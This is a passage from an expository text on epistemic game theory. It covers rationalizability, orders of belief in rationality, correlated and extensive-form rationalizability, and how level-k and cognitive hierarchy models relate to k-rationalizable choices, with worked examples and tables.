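The proof of the converse uses a small type structure built for the game, with one type for each rationalizable action. Each rationalizable action is a best reply to some belief about the other player's rationalizable actions. Its type holds that belief and pairs each of the other player's actions with that action's own type. All these action-type pairs are rational, and every type is certain that the other player's pair is one of them, so the pairs all belong to R(1), R(2) and every later set. In Bernheim's four-by-four game, the structure has three types per player.

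Bernheim and Pearce asserted in 1984 that rationalizable actions are those consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Tan and Werlang gave the claim a formal basis by constructing the belief hierarchies from scratch, requiring only that different layers of a player's beliefs assign the same probability to the same event. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a player's own hierarchy determines their belief about the other player's whole infinite hierarchy, so each hierarchy can serve as a type. Tan and Werlang proved that a rational player with m layers of knowledge of rationality chooses an action that survives m + 1 rounds of elimination. They also stated the converse, but left its proof to working papers. According to Friedenberg and Keisler, later attempts to prove it led researchers to identify completeness as the key property.

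*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) proves that the rationalizable actions are exactly those played in what it calls a posteriori equilibria. Such an equilibrium can be described with a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. The players may disagree about how the mediator chooses, but following the recommendation is a best reply for every player, even one who had thought that recommendation impossible. The proof shows that a player who receives a rationalizable recommendation can hold the belief that justifies it and, conversely, that the recommended actions form a best-reply set. Rationalizable play is therefore a form of equilibrium play in which players may have different prior beliefs. Most economic applications assume that players share the same prior beliefs.

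Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, follows Brandenburger in calling the link between rationalizability and common belief in rationality the Fundamental Theorem of Epistemic Game Theory. Textbooks often state the theorem for complete type structures, but Friedenberg and Keisler showed that this version is false without further conditions. For every finite two-player game where no action is a best reply to all beliefs, they found a complete type structure in which no combination of actions and types gives common belief in rationality.

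A rationalizable action may need a different type at each order. For every m, a complete structure has a type that puts the action in R(m), but common belief requires a single type that does so for all m. Similarly, for every m there is a positive number below 1/m, but no positive number is below 1/m for all m.

Each type in Friedenberg and Keisler's first construction is an infinite sequence of whole numbers. The first number determines which actions are best replies for the type, and the second limits how many orders of belief in rationality it can satisfy. This limit is always finite but can be as large as we like. The structure is nevertheless complete. Completeness does not require a type that gives probability 1 to every R(m), because such a type would have to give probability 1 to the pairs that belong to all of them, and there are no such pairs.

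The gap disappears if the set of types is compact and the belief map is continuous, because the shrinking sets of types then have a member in common. It also disappears if the structure includes every hierarchy that some finite type structure can generate. Both parts of the benchmark theorem hold for each finite order m in any complete structure, even without these conditions, so the k-rationalizable sets rest on weaker assumptions than the rationalizable set does.

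### Players who cannot think further

R(m) depends only on a player's first m orders of belief, so a player who has no beliefs beyond those can satisfy it. Ordinary types can therefore be useful for describing people who can follow only a few steps of reasoning, even though the types themselves have beliefs of every order.

*Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) models such players by limiting the events to which they can assign probabilities. In one example, Ann and Bob are unsure whether an economic variable is high or low. Two of Bob's types believe it is high, but one thinks Ann agrees and the other thinks she believes it is low. Ann can assign a probability to these two types together but not to either separately. She can therefore believe that Bob thinks the variable is high, but she has no belief about what Bob thinks she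 thinks. Kets says Ann has a depth of reasoning of 2.

Brandenburger and colleagues show how to translate a model with finite-order beliefs, of the kind Aviad Heifetz and Willemien Kets have studied, into an ordinary type structure. In the original model, some types have no beliefs. A player who thinks the other might be of such a type cannot be certain that the other is rational. The translation keeps this player's belief about play and adds the belief that whatever the other player does is irrational. The player's best replies stay the same, and the player still does not believe the other is rational, so every R(m) permits the same actions in both models. The translation works if the model includes every possible belief about play and no action is a best reply to all of them.

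Kets proves that in games where players are unsure of the payoffs, ordinary types cannot in general reproduce the equilibrium behaviour of players with finite depth of reasoning. Ordinary types allow choices to depend on beliefs of very high order, and a player of finite depth cannot calculate the expected payoff against such an opponent. She reports that the same problem arises for a version of rationalizability suited to these games.

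A finite depth of reasoning also differs from a finite order of rationality. Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, considers two people who sit across a table and look each other in the eye. Each believes that they have eye contact, believes that the other believes it, and so on, yet neither has to work through these statements one by one. The higher-order events occur whenever the eye contact does, so even players of limited depth can have common belief in it. By the same reasoning, they could have common belief in rationality if something equally public made everyone's rationality evident, but it is hard to see what would do that in a laboratory game between strangers.

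Even a slight doubt about other players' depth of reasoning can change predictions when payoffs are uncertain. *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, by Weinstein, Zuazo-Garin and Germano, recounts an earlier result by Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz that for any type with several rationalizable actions, there is a nearby type with only one. *Robust multiplicity* (2018) shows that if players reason to infinite depth but have only almost-common belief that everyone does, some types have several rationalizable actions and all nearby types have the same ones.

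### What a choice reveals about a player's order

The first part of the benchmark theorem implies that a player's choice can set an upper bound on their order. If an action belongs to S(m) but not to S(m + 1), a player who chooses it has order at most m.

The second part shows that the observer cannot lower this bound without assuming something about beliefs. In a complete structure, some type of order m would choose that action. One such assumption is that there is an anchor, meaning some unreasoned behaviour from which all players start their reasoning.

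The three-type example shows why there is no lower bound on a player's order. A player who names 1 might be of type t1 and have common belief in rationality, or of type t2 and have an order of exactly 2. The player might also be of type t3, in which case the choice is not rational, because t3 expects a 3 and should name 2. Since 1 is rationalizable, naming it places no upper limit on the player's order either.

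The same applies to groups. If 30 per cent of the players name 4 or 5 in the five-number game, at least 30 per cent have an order of at most 1. All of the remaining 70 per cent might have an order of 2 or more, or none of them might.

Rationalizable play is not good evidence of common belief in rationality, because it can also arise in a way that Zambrano describes in *Epistemic conditions for rationalizability*. Suppose that in some range of situations the players' actions make up a set Z, everyone is rational, and everyone knows that the actions will come from Z. Each action in Z is then a best reply to a belief about the other players' actions in Z, so Z is a best-reply set and all its actions are rationalizable. People might know Z from long experience of how others play, without ever having considered whether those others are rational.

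### When players are less than certain

The definition of R(m) requires probability 1 at every step, but few people are certain that a stranger is rational. The confidence needed to rule out an action depends on the payoffs. In the two-by-two game, Row's threshold for Right is 1/6, so Down is ruled out only if Row is more than 5/6 sure that Column is rational.

If Down's payoff against Right were 99 instead of 5, Row would need to be more than 99 per cent sure. Therefore, no single probability below 1 is high enough for every game, although each finite game has one that is high enough for it.

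To see this, suppose that each round of the recursion requires a player to give the surviving actions a probability of at least p instead of 1. If the original recursion removes an action x, some mixture beats x by at least d against all the surviving actions. Against actions removed earlier, the mixture might do worse than x, by at most L. A player who gives the surviving actions a probability of at least p therefore expects the mixture to beat x by at least pd − (1 − p)L. This is positive whenever p is greater than L/(L + d), so x is still not a best reply. A finite game has finitely many removed actions, so some p below 1 is high enough for all of them, and the recursion then removes the same actions as before. For Down in the two-by-two game, d is 1 and L is 5, which gives the threshold of 5/6 again.

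In the undercutting game with numbers up to 5, removing 4 is the most demanding step, because 4 wins only against 5. Suppose a player gives 5 a probability of 1/4 and divides the rest so that 1, 2 and 3 each also win with probability 1/4. Then 4 is a best reply. Any smaller probability of 5 makes one of the lower numbers better, so players need to be more than 3/4 sure at each step. Removing 3 requires only 2/3, and removing 2 only 1/2. If the numbers go up to 100, the threshold for removing 99 is 98/99, so a player who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the other will carelessly name 100 can have a good reason to name 99.

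Common p-belief extends this weaker requirement to all orders. Players p-believe an event if they give it a probability of at least p. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) defines an event E as common p-belief when some event F has occurred, everyone p-believes F whenever it occurs, and F implies that everyone p-believes E. Eye contact meets the condition that everyone p-believes F whenever it occurs, with p equal to 1, because two people who make eye contact are both certain that they have.

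Hu (2007), in *On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality*, proved that players with common p-belief in rationality choose actions he calls p-rationalizable. His result covers games with infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact. In such games the p-rationalizable actions come close to the rationalizable ones as p approaches 1, though the two sets need not coincide at any p below 1. Assuming certainty is therefore harmless when players are nearly sure of each other's rationality, but it is a poor simplification when they have serious doubts. Even a few rounds of elimination can require a great deal of confidence, as the game with 100 numbers shows.

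Confidence may also vary with the order of belief. A player could be 95 per cent sure that the other is rational but only 60 per cent sure that the other believes the same of them. Weinstein and colleagues allow for this by replacing the single p with a sequence of probabilities, one for each order.

*Bounded rationality and correlated equilibria* adds a common prior, so players start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have different information. If everyone always believes that the others will play rationally with a probability of at least p, then under a common prior the others must actually do so at least that often. The paper places no restrictions on what players do when they are not rational, and finds that the set of possible outcomes varies continuously with p. In the two-by-two game without a common prior, by contrast, Down becomes available to a rational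 Row all at once, when Row's required confidence in Column falls to 5/6.

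## Theorems: more players, infinite choices and sequential moves

The definitions and proofs so far cover two players who choose at the same time from finite lists of actions. Some need changes when there are more players, infinitely many actions, or sequential moves.

### Beliefs about two other players

With three players, a player's belief is a probability distribution over combinations of the other two players' actions. The belief is independent if the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions, and correlated otherwise.

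Brandenburger and Dekel give a game whose outcome depends on this difference. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A, B or C. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Players 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U, L** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0 |
| **U, R** | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **D, L** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
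| **D, R** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 |

For player 3, A is a bet on U and C is a bet on D. B is a bet, with a smaller prize, that the other two players will choose either U with L or D with R. If player 3 thinks each of these pairs has probability 1/2, A and C each have an expected payoff of 0.5 and B gives 0.7 for certain, so B is the best reply.

No independent belief makes B a best reply. Let p be the probability of U and r the probability of L. The chance of a match is rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The better of A and C has an expected payoff equal to that larger number, while B's expected payoff is at most 0.7 times it.

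If players may hold only independent beliefs, the first round removes B. Against A and C, player 1 always gets 1 from U and 0 from D, and player 2 always gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so the second round removes D and R. The third round removes C, and only U, L and A remain. If players may hold correlated beliefs, every action survives. B survives as a bet on a match, A and C as bets on U and D, and players 1 and 2 can each justify either action by expecting B and a match.

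An action is independently k-rationalizable if it survives k rounds of the recursion when every belief must be independent, and correlated k-rationalizable if it survives when any belief is allowed. Only the correlated version always leaves the same actions as repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions. The dominance proof for two players still works if each "column" is a combination of the other players' actions, but the weights it produces may form a correlated belief. In the example, no mixture of A and C strictly dominates B, because it would need to play A with probability above 0.7 to beat B against U and L, and C with probability above 0.7 to beat B against D and R.

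Bernheim and Pearce defined rationalizability with independent beliefs. Bernheim argued that in a noncooperative game the choices of two players are independent events, because neither can affect the other. If players can communicate beforehand, he wanted the communication modelled as part of the game. Brandenburger and Dekel think independence suits a "laboratory" situation, in which the players sit in separate rooms before they learn what game they will play. They prefer to allow correlated beliefs when players may coordinate through signals that the model leaves out, such as sunspots.

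Bernheim's argument shows that one player's choice cannot cause another's, but beliefs about those choices can be correlated without causation. Suppose player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 had the same teacher, and that the teacher recommends either U and L or D and R, but doesn't know which. Player 3 then has exactly the belief that justifies B, even if everyone sits in a separate room. An observer who assumes that beliefs must be independent will conclude from this choice that player 3 is irrational. The correlated version is therefore the safer benchmark for someone who doesn't know what the players believe. From here on, "k-rationalizable" allows correlated beliefs when there are three or more players.

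### A posteriori equilibrium

The correlated version of rationalizability matches a posteriori equilibrium, the concept with the mediator's private recommendations. That concept refines subjective correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In subjective correlated equilibrium, players receive private signals before they act and may disagree about how likely each signal is. Each player's plan for responding to the signals must maximize his or her expected payoff, as judged before any signal arrives. This allows a player to plan a foolish action after a signal that he or she considers impossible.

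The two-by-two game from the start shows the gap. Suppose Column will see a green or red light. Column is certain it will be green, and plans to choose Left on green and Right on red. Row does not see the light, thinks both colours equally likely, and so chooses Down. Column's plan is optimal before the light is seen, because Column gives red no chance. Yet Right is strictly dominated, and Down is not rationalizable. Brandenburger and Dekel use a similar example to explain why they work with a posteriori equilibrium, which requires a best reply even after red and so rules out Column's plan.

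They prove that the match covers payoffs as well as actions. Players' correlated rationalizable payoffs are exactly those they can expect in some a posteriori equilibrium once they have their private information. In the three-player game, a mediator could toss a fair coin and recommend U, L and B on heads, and D, R and B on tails. Players 1 and 2 each get 2 by following the recommendation and 0 by deviating alone. Player 3 is told to choose B either way, so learns nothing about the coin and still prefers a certain 0.7 to a 50% chance of 1. Compared with U, L and A, which pays everyone 1, players 1 and 2 do better and player 3 does worse.

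Independent rationalizability also has a counterpart, an a posteriori equilibrium in which each player, after any possible signal, regards the others' choices as independent. The coin-tossing mediator fails this condition because player 3 knows that the other two recommendations depend on the same coin.

Brandenburger and Dekel obtain Nash equilibrium by adding three assumptions: any two players hold the same belief about a third, players regard the others' choices as independent, and private information does not change what anyone expects the others to do.

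### Two firms and three firms

Bernheim applied rationalizability to firms that decide how much to produce without knowing what their competitors will produce. In a simple version, each firm chooses a quantity between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is the total quantity. If Q is greater than 1, the price is negative and the firms pay to get rid of their output.

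Suppose a firm expects the others to produce m in total, on average. Its expected profit from producing q is q(1 − q − m), which is highest at q = (1 − m)/2, or at 0 if m is greater than 1. Only the expected total matters, so it makes no difference here whether beliefs are independent or correlated.

With two firms, m lies between 0 and 1 in the first round, so best replies lie between 0 and 1/2. In the second round, each firm expects the other to produce at most 1/2, so it produces at least 1/4. The surviving interval keeps shrinking in later rounds.

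| Round | Lowest quantity left | Highest quantity left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 3/8 |
| 5 | 5/16 | 11/32 |

Each interval is half as wide as the one before. The only quantity in all of them is 1/3, the Nash equilibrium quantity, which is the best reply to itself. After ten rounds the interval is less than 0.001 wide, but no finite number of rounds eliminates every quantity other than 1/3.

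A very small difference in the quantity a firm chooses can therefore change the bound on its order of rationality. A quantity of 0.30 survives three rounds of elimination but not four, so a firm that chooses it has an order of at most 3. A quantity of 0.34 survives six rounds but not seven, so the bound is 6, whereas 1/3 survives every round and sets no bound. Yet a firm that expects its competitor to produce 1/3 loses only about 0.04 per cent of its profit by choosing 0.34 instead. If firms must choose quantities in whole hundredths, elimination stops after eight rounds with both 0.33 and 0.34 left, so 0.34 no longer sets a bound either.

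With three firms, the first round again removes every quantity above 1/2. Any firm's two competitors can then produce anything from 0 to 1 between them, so every quantity from 0 to 1/2 is still a best reply to some belief, and elimination stops. Each firm produces 1/4 in the Nash equilibrium, but every quantity up to 1/2, the monopoly output, is rationalizable. Bernheim notes that only extreme and perhaps improbable beliefs justify the extreme quantities. For example, a firm that produces nothing must expect both competitors to produce 1/2, and must believe that each of them expects the other two firms to produce nothing.

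The results differ because a firm reduces its output by half a unit for every extra unit it expects from its competitors. With one competitor, this halves the range of possible outputs in each round, but with two, the range of their total output is twice as wide as the range for each one, which cancels the halving.

The same calculation applies to firms that each choose their best reply to what the others produced last time. If two such firms start at 0, they produce 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8, and approach 1/3. Three firms that start at 0 all produce 1/2 next, then 0, and keep alternating between the two. Bernheim proved more generally that, when best replies vary smoothly, there is a continuum of rationalizable actions whenever the equilibrium is not unique or this adjustment process can fail to reach it.

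### When infinitely many rounds are not enough

In the two-firm game, infinitely many rounds of elimination are enough, because a further round would not remove the remaining choice, 1/3. Some other infinite games need more rounds even after infinitely many.

Suppose two players each choose Out, Bet or a positive whole number. Out always gives a payoff of 1. Bet gives 2 if the other player chooses a number, and 0 otherwise. Choosing 1 always gives 0. Choosing a higher number gives 3 if the other player chooses the number just below it, and 0 otherwise.

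The first round removes 1, because Out always does better. Naming 2 could win only against 1, so the second round removes 2, the third removes 3, and so on. Bet survives each of these rounds. After k rounds, a player can still think that the other will name k + 1 or k + 2 with equal probability, in which case Bet pays 2 and the best number has an expected payoff of 1.5. After all the finite rounds, no number is left, so Bet pays 0 against everything that remains, and one more round removes it.

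Bet is therefore k-rationalizable for every k, but it belongs to no best-reply set, and a player with common belief in rationality would not choose it. The recursion and the best-reply sets always give the same strategies in finite games, but here they give different ones.

Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, recount that Barton Lipman identified this problem in 1994 and showed that continuing to remove actions for as long as necessary solves it. In his example, a second infinite series of rounds is enough. Chen and colleagues constructed a game that needs uncountably many rounds, too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, even with several such series in a row.

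In one example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. The game orders these numbers so that 1 comes last and every nonempty set of them has a first member. The usual order lacks the second property because there is no smallest number above 0. Choosing 1 always gives a payoff of 1. Any other number gives 2 if it comes later in the order than the other player's number, and 0 otherwise. The first number in the order can never come later than the other player's, so it always gives 0 and is strictly dominated by 1. Once it is removed, the next number is dominated for the same reason. Each round removes one number, and uncountably many must be removed before only 1 is left.

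In infinite games it also matters whether a removed action can still dominate others. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2025) discusses a single player who names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every number is strictly dominated, because there is always a larger one. Suppose an analyst first removes every number above 1/2 and then every number below it. If only the remaining numbers count as alternatives, nothing dominates 1/2, and the analyst wrongly concludes that 1/2 is a reasonable choice. The same procedure could have left any other number. If removed numbers still count, the analyst removes 1/2 too and nothing is left, which is correct because the player has no best choice.

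Chen and colleagues proved that the order of elimination is also irrelevant in infinite games if actions are compared with removed ones. Crescenzi, who considers dominance by single actions only, found that the simpler procedure gives the same result exactly when, in every set where it can stop, every dominated action is dominated by an undominated one. The one-player example fails this condition because for every number above 1/2 there is a larger one.

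These difficulties do not arise in many games that economists use. Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* that the simpler procedure leaves the same non-empty set, whatever the order of elimination, if the action sets are compact and the payoffs continuous. The game between the quantity-setting firms meets both conditions. The difficulties also do not arise in experiments that offer a finite list of choices.

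### Surprising moves

When players move in sequence, a player may see a move they had thought impossible. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021), in *The implications of finite-order reasoning*, use a small game tree to show how this affects reasoning about rationality. Ann moves first, choosing either In or Out. Out ends the game and gives her 3. After In, Ann chooses U or D and Bob chooses L or R at the same time. Ann's payoff is listed first.

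| After In | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

A plan specifies what a player would do at every point he or she might reach. Ann's plans are Out, In followed by U, and In followed by D. A rational Ann never plans In followed by D, since it gives her at most 2. The ordinary recursion, applied to plans, removes this one and then stops. Bob can still plan R, because if he is certain that Ann will choose Out, he does not expect his plan to matter. If Bob might choose R, Ann has a reason to choose Out.

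This leaves open what Bob would think if Ann chose In after all. To describe that, we need to specify his belief at every point where he might have to move, including points he does not expect to reach. A player strongly believes a statement if he gives it probability 1 at the start and at every later point where the moves he has seen are compatible with it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational and then sees her choose In, he must conclude that she will play U, because In followed by D would be irrational. This way of interpreting earlier moves is called forward induction.

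Pearce's 1984 paper turned this reasoning into a procedure called extensive-form rationalizability. A plan survives each round only if it is a best reply at every point it can reach, given beliefs that the other player is following a surviving plan for as long as the observed moves allow.

| Round | Ann's plans left | Bob's plans left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out; In then U | L, R |
| 2 | Out; In then U | L |
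| 3 | In then U | L |

In round 2, Bob takes In as a sign that Ann will play U, so he chooses L. In round 3, Ann expects L, so she plays In and then U, which gives her 4 instead of the 3 she would get from Out. Neither has to be certain. After In, L is at least as good for Bob as R if he gives U a probability of at least 2/3, and In followed by U is at least as good for Ann as Out if she gives L a probability of at least 3/4.

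In *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, Battigalli (1997) considers the objection that a player who sees a surprising move has little reason to keep believing that the other is rational. The other player may even have made the move to look irrational and gain from it. Battigalli replies that the theory doesn't require common belief in rationality at points that rational players would never reach. Players share that belief at the start, and each also has a ranked list of weaker hypotheses to fall back on. At every point they use the strongest hypothesis that the moves so far have not refuted. This removes the apparent contradiction, but the ranked list is an extra assumption about how people respond to surprises, which rationality alone does not imply.

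### Finite orders of strong belief

We can count orders as before, with strong belief in place of belief. A player who is rational at every point the plan can reach has order 1. A player who also strongly believes that the other player is rational has order 2. Order 3 also requires strong belief that the other player has order 2, and so on. Brandenburger and colleagues recount that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi proved in 2002 that, in a complete type structure, these orders match the rounds of extensive-form rationalizability exactly. Ann's choice of Out would then mean her order is at most 2.

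An observer who doesn't know the type structure can't draw this conclusion. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob is "tough" and will play R in the hope of getting 4, Bob is sure that she is sure of this, and so on. If Ann is rational, she then chooses Out. If she chooses In, she refutes Bob's belief that she is rational, so strong belief no longer restricts what he expects her to do next. He may expect D and play R, as assumed. Out is therefore compatible with strong belief in rationality at every order, although the third round of extensive-form rationalizability removes it.

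This cannot happen in one-shot games, where no type structure permits an action that the recursion has removed. The proof uses the fact that, under ordinary belief, someone who is certain of a statement is also certain of everything that follows from it. Strong belief lacks this property. For example, "Ann chooses Out" implies "Ann chooses Out or In followed by U". Bob can strongly believe the first statement and still expect D after In, because In refutes that statement. But In does not refute the second statement, so if Bob strongly believed that one, he would have to expect U.

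Brandenburger and colleagues describe what finite orders permit when the type structure is unknown. They define an m-best response sequence, which starts with the set of all plans in the game, followed by m more sets, each contained in the one before. Every plan in these later sets must be a best reply, at each point it can reach, to beliefs under which the player strongly believes in all the earlier sets of the other player's plans. Any other plan that is a best reply to the same beliefs must also be in the set. In Ann and Bob's game, one such sequence has Out for Ann and both L and R for Bob in every set after the first.

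In every type structure, the plans compatible with orders 1 to m form an m-best response sequence. The converse, that every such sequence comes from some type structure, holds in games that satisfy a condition the paper calls generic, which is roughly that any plan that is a best reply to some beliefs is the only best reply to some, perhaps different, beliefs. In these games, a plan is therefore compatible with order m exactly when it appears in the last set of some m-best response sequence. The theorem covers two players, and the paper notes that it extends to more if players may hold correlated beliefs about the others and may respond to one player's irrational move by doubting everyone's rationality.

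The result changes what an experimenter can infer about a player's order. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. When two players play it three times, extensive-form rationalizability removes cooperation from the third period, then the second, then the first. For a range of payoffs, a player who cooperates in the second period can still have an order of 2, because the player may have planned to defect if the first period had gone differently. Only a player who would cooperate in the second period whatever the other did in the first must have an order below 2. An experimenter can identify such a player by asking for complete plans, but not by watching a single play.

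In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue. Each would rather end it now than have the other end it at the next turn, but would do better still if the game reached their own next turn. Suppose there are five turns, and Ann moves on the first, third and fifth. If she plans to end the game on the fifth turn, her order is at most 2, and if she plans to end it on the third, her order is at most 4. Extensive-form rationalizability gives the same bounds.

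Bob's choices put no upper bound on his order of rationality. If both players expect Ann to end the game immediately, Bob gets to move only after she has surprised him. He may then believe that she will continue again, in which case continuing is rational for him too. Ann can't justify continuing in this way, because she forms her first expectations before anything has surprised her. An experimenter who sees her continue can therefore infer an upper bound on her order of rationality.

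## Theorems: level-k and cognitive hierarchy models beside k-rationalizability

Bernheim held that players who are not perfectly rational can still make rationalizable, or nearly rationalizable, choices. For example, suppose that in each round players best-reply to the others' last choices. After k rounds their choices are k-rationalizable, wherever they started, because their first reply is a best reply to some choice, their second is a best reply to a best reply, and so on. In a finite game, all their choices are therefore rationalizable from some round onward. In the undercutting game with numbers up to 5, two players who both start at 5 then name 4, 3, 2 and 1, and stay at 1.

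A player can also run through such a series of replies mentally before making a single choice. Two widely used models of bounded reasoning, the level-k model and the cognitive hierarchy model, build on this idea. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys evidence that such models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. Bernheim's conclusion also holds for the level-k model, but not for the cognitive hierarchy model.

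### The level-k model

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, introduced the level-k model in the mid-1990s to describe choices in laboratory games. The model starts from an anchor, or level 0, which is a probability distribution over each player's actions that represents behaviour without strategic thought. Researchers often assume a uniform anchor, which makes every action equally likely. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to the anchor, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on.

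Let L(1) contain every best reply to the anchor. An action belongs to L(k + 1) if it is a best reply to some belief that puts probability 1 on the other player's actions in L(k). The k-rationalizable sets S(k) follow the same rule after the first step, but S(1) contains every action that is a best reply to some belief, not only to the anchor. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that the anchor may describe actual level-0 players, who do not reason, or it may exist only in the minds of level-1 players.

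With a uniform anchor in the two-by-two game, a level-1 Row chooses Down and a level-1 Column chooses Left. From level 2 on, Row expects Left and chooses Up. So L(k) can change completely from one level to the next, whereas S(k) can only shrink or stay the same.

The choice of anchor can determine whether level-k players reach the equilibrium. In Bernheim's four-by-four game, a uniform anchor leads both players to their second action, the equilibrium action, at every level from 1 up. If level-0 players instead choose a1 and b1, A's choices from level 1 on repeat the cycle a3, a3, a1, a1. B's choices also keep switching between b1 and b3, so neither player chooses the equilibrium action at any level.

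### Why level-k actions are k-rationalizable

Every action in L(k) is k-rationalizable, whatever the anchor. The proof is by induction. An action in L(1) is a best reply to the anchor, which is one possible belief about play, so it belongs to S(1). Now suppose that L(k) is contained in S(k) for both players. Any action in L(k + 1) is a best reply to a belief that puts probability 1 on L(k), and therefore on S(k), so it belongs to S(k + 1).

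In the undercutting game, the k-rationalizable set is usually larger than the level-k set. The next table compares them for three anchors when the numbers go up to 5. Under the uniform anchor, 1 is the best reply at level 1, so players at level 1 and above all name 1.

| k | Level-k choice, uniform anchor | Level-k choice, anchor names 3 | Level-k choice, anchor names 5 | k-rationalizable numbers |
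|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| **4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap grows with the number of actions. If the numbers go up to 100 and the anchor is 50, a level-10 player names 40, while every number up to 90 is 10-rationalizable. No player above level 0 names anything higher than 49.

Because the inclusion holds for every anchor, an experimenter can rule out high levels without knowing the anchor. Someone who names 3 in the five-number game cannot be at level 3 or above. Ruling out levels 1 and 2 requires an assumption about the anchor. If the anchor is uniform, nobody above level 0 names 3.

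If elimination leaves each player a single action, the anchor does not affect what players at high enough levels choose. In the five-number game, a level-4 player names 1 whatever the anchor, but with 100 numbers this is guaranteed only from level 99 up. If the anchor uses only rationalizable actions, players at every level choose rationalizable actions, because a best reply to a belief about rationalizable actions is itself rationalizable.

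### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-5 player in the level-k model is certain that everyone else is at level 4. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this assumption with the belief that other players occupy all the lower levels, including level 0. Let f(h) be the share of level-h players in the population. A level-k player gives level h the weight

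f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player knows the true relative shares of the lower levels but ignores anyone at the same level or higher. Camerer and colleagues attribute this omission to overconfidence and to limits on what the brain can work out.

The level-1 choice is again a best reply to the anchor. The level-k choice is a best reply to the average of the anchor and the choices of levels 1 to k − 1, using the weights above. Camerer and colleagues use a uniform anchor and assume that players at a level with several best replies choose among them with equal probability.

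Camerer, Ho and Chong assume that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of level-h players is f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, where τ is the average level. The ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players is then τ/k, which falls as k rises. They expect such a fall because each further step requires all the earlier calculations and one more. Based on experiments, they suggest a τ of about 1.5.

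Beliefs in the cognitive hierarchy model become more accurate at higher levels because the player leaves out a smaller part of the population, and neighbouring levels eventually hold nearly the same beliefs. In the level-k model, beliefs move further from the truth. A level-10 player, for example, thinks everyone else is at level 9, but few people are. Camerer and colleagues also object to the level-k model's predictions in a game where firms want to enter a market only if few others do. Firms at even levels do the opposite of firms at odd levels, so the predicted entry rate jumps as demand rises, while the observed rate changes smoothly.

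### Non-rationalizable choices in the cognitive hierarchy

The greater accuracy has a drawback for anyone who uses k-rationalizability as a benchmark, because a level-k player can choose an action that is not k-rationalizable. In the two-by-two game with a uniform anchor and a mean of 1.5, Column chooses Left at every level from 1 up, so only level 0 chooses Right, and it does so half the time. A level-2 Row weighs levels 0 and 1 in the ratio 1 to 1.5, which gives level 0 a weight of 0.4 and Right a probability of 0.2. That probability is above the threshold of 1/6, so Row expects a payoff of 1 from Down and only 0.8 from Up. Row therefore chooses Down, which is not 2-rationalizable.

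| Row's level | Probability of Right, mean 1.5 | Row's choice | Probability of Right, mean 1 | Row's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | Down | 0.50 | Down |
| **2** | 0.20 | Down | 0.25 | Down |
| **3** | 0.14 | Up | 0.20 | Down |
| **4** | 0.12 | Up | 0.19 | Down |
| **Very high** | 0.11 | Up | 0.18 | Down |

With a mean of 1.5, Row returns to Up at level 3 and stays there. In general, once both players' choices at some level form a Nash equilibrium, all higher levels make the same choices. The next level's belief is an average of the previous level's belief and certainty that the opponent will play the equilibrium action, and the same reply is best against both.

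With a mean of τ = 1, Row chooses Down at every level. The weight Row places on level 0 never falls below that level's true share of the population, e^(−τ), so the same result holds whenever e^(−τ)/2 is at least 1/6, which means τ is at most about 1.1. Bernheim's conclusion fails here because more steps of reasoning never lead Row to a rationalizable action.

Yet Down is the better choice for Row if 37 per cent of Column players really are at level 0, as a mean of 1 implies. Right then has a probability of 0.18, so Down earns 0.92 on average and Up earns 0.82. A Row player who believed in Column's rationality would choose Up and earn less. A strategy outside the k-rationalizable set can therefore earn more than one inside it when some players do not reason.

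Violations become rarer as the average level τ rises. Camerer and colleagues show that when τ is much larger than k, a level-k player puts almost all the weight on level k − 1 and behaves much as in the level-k model. In the two-by-two game, Row chooses Up from level 2 on whenever τ is above 2.

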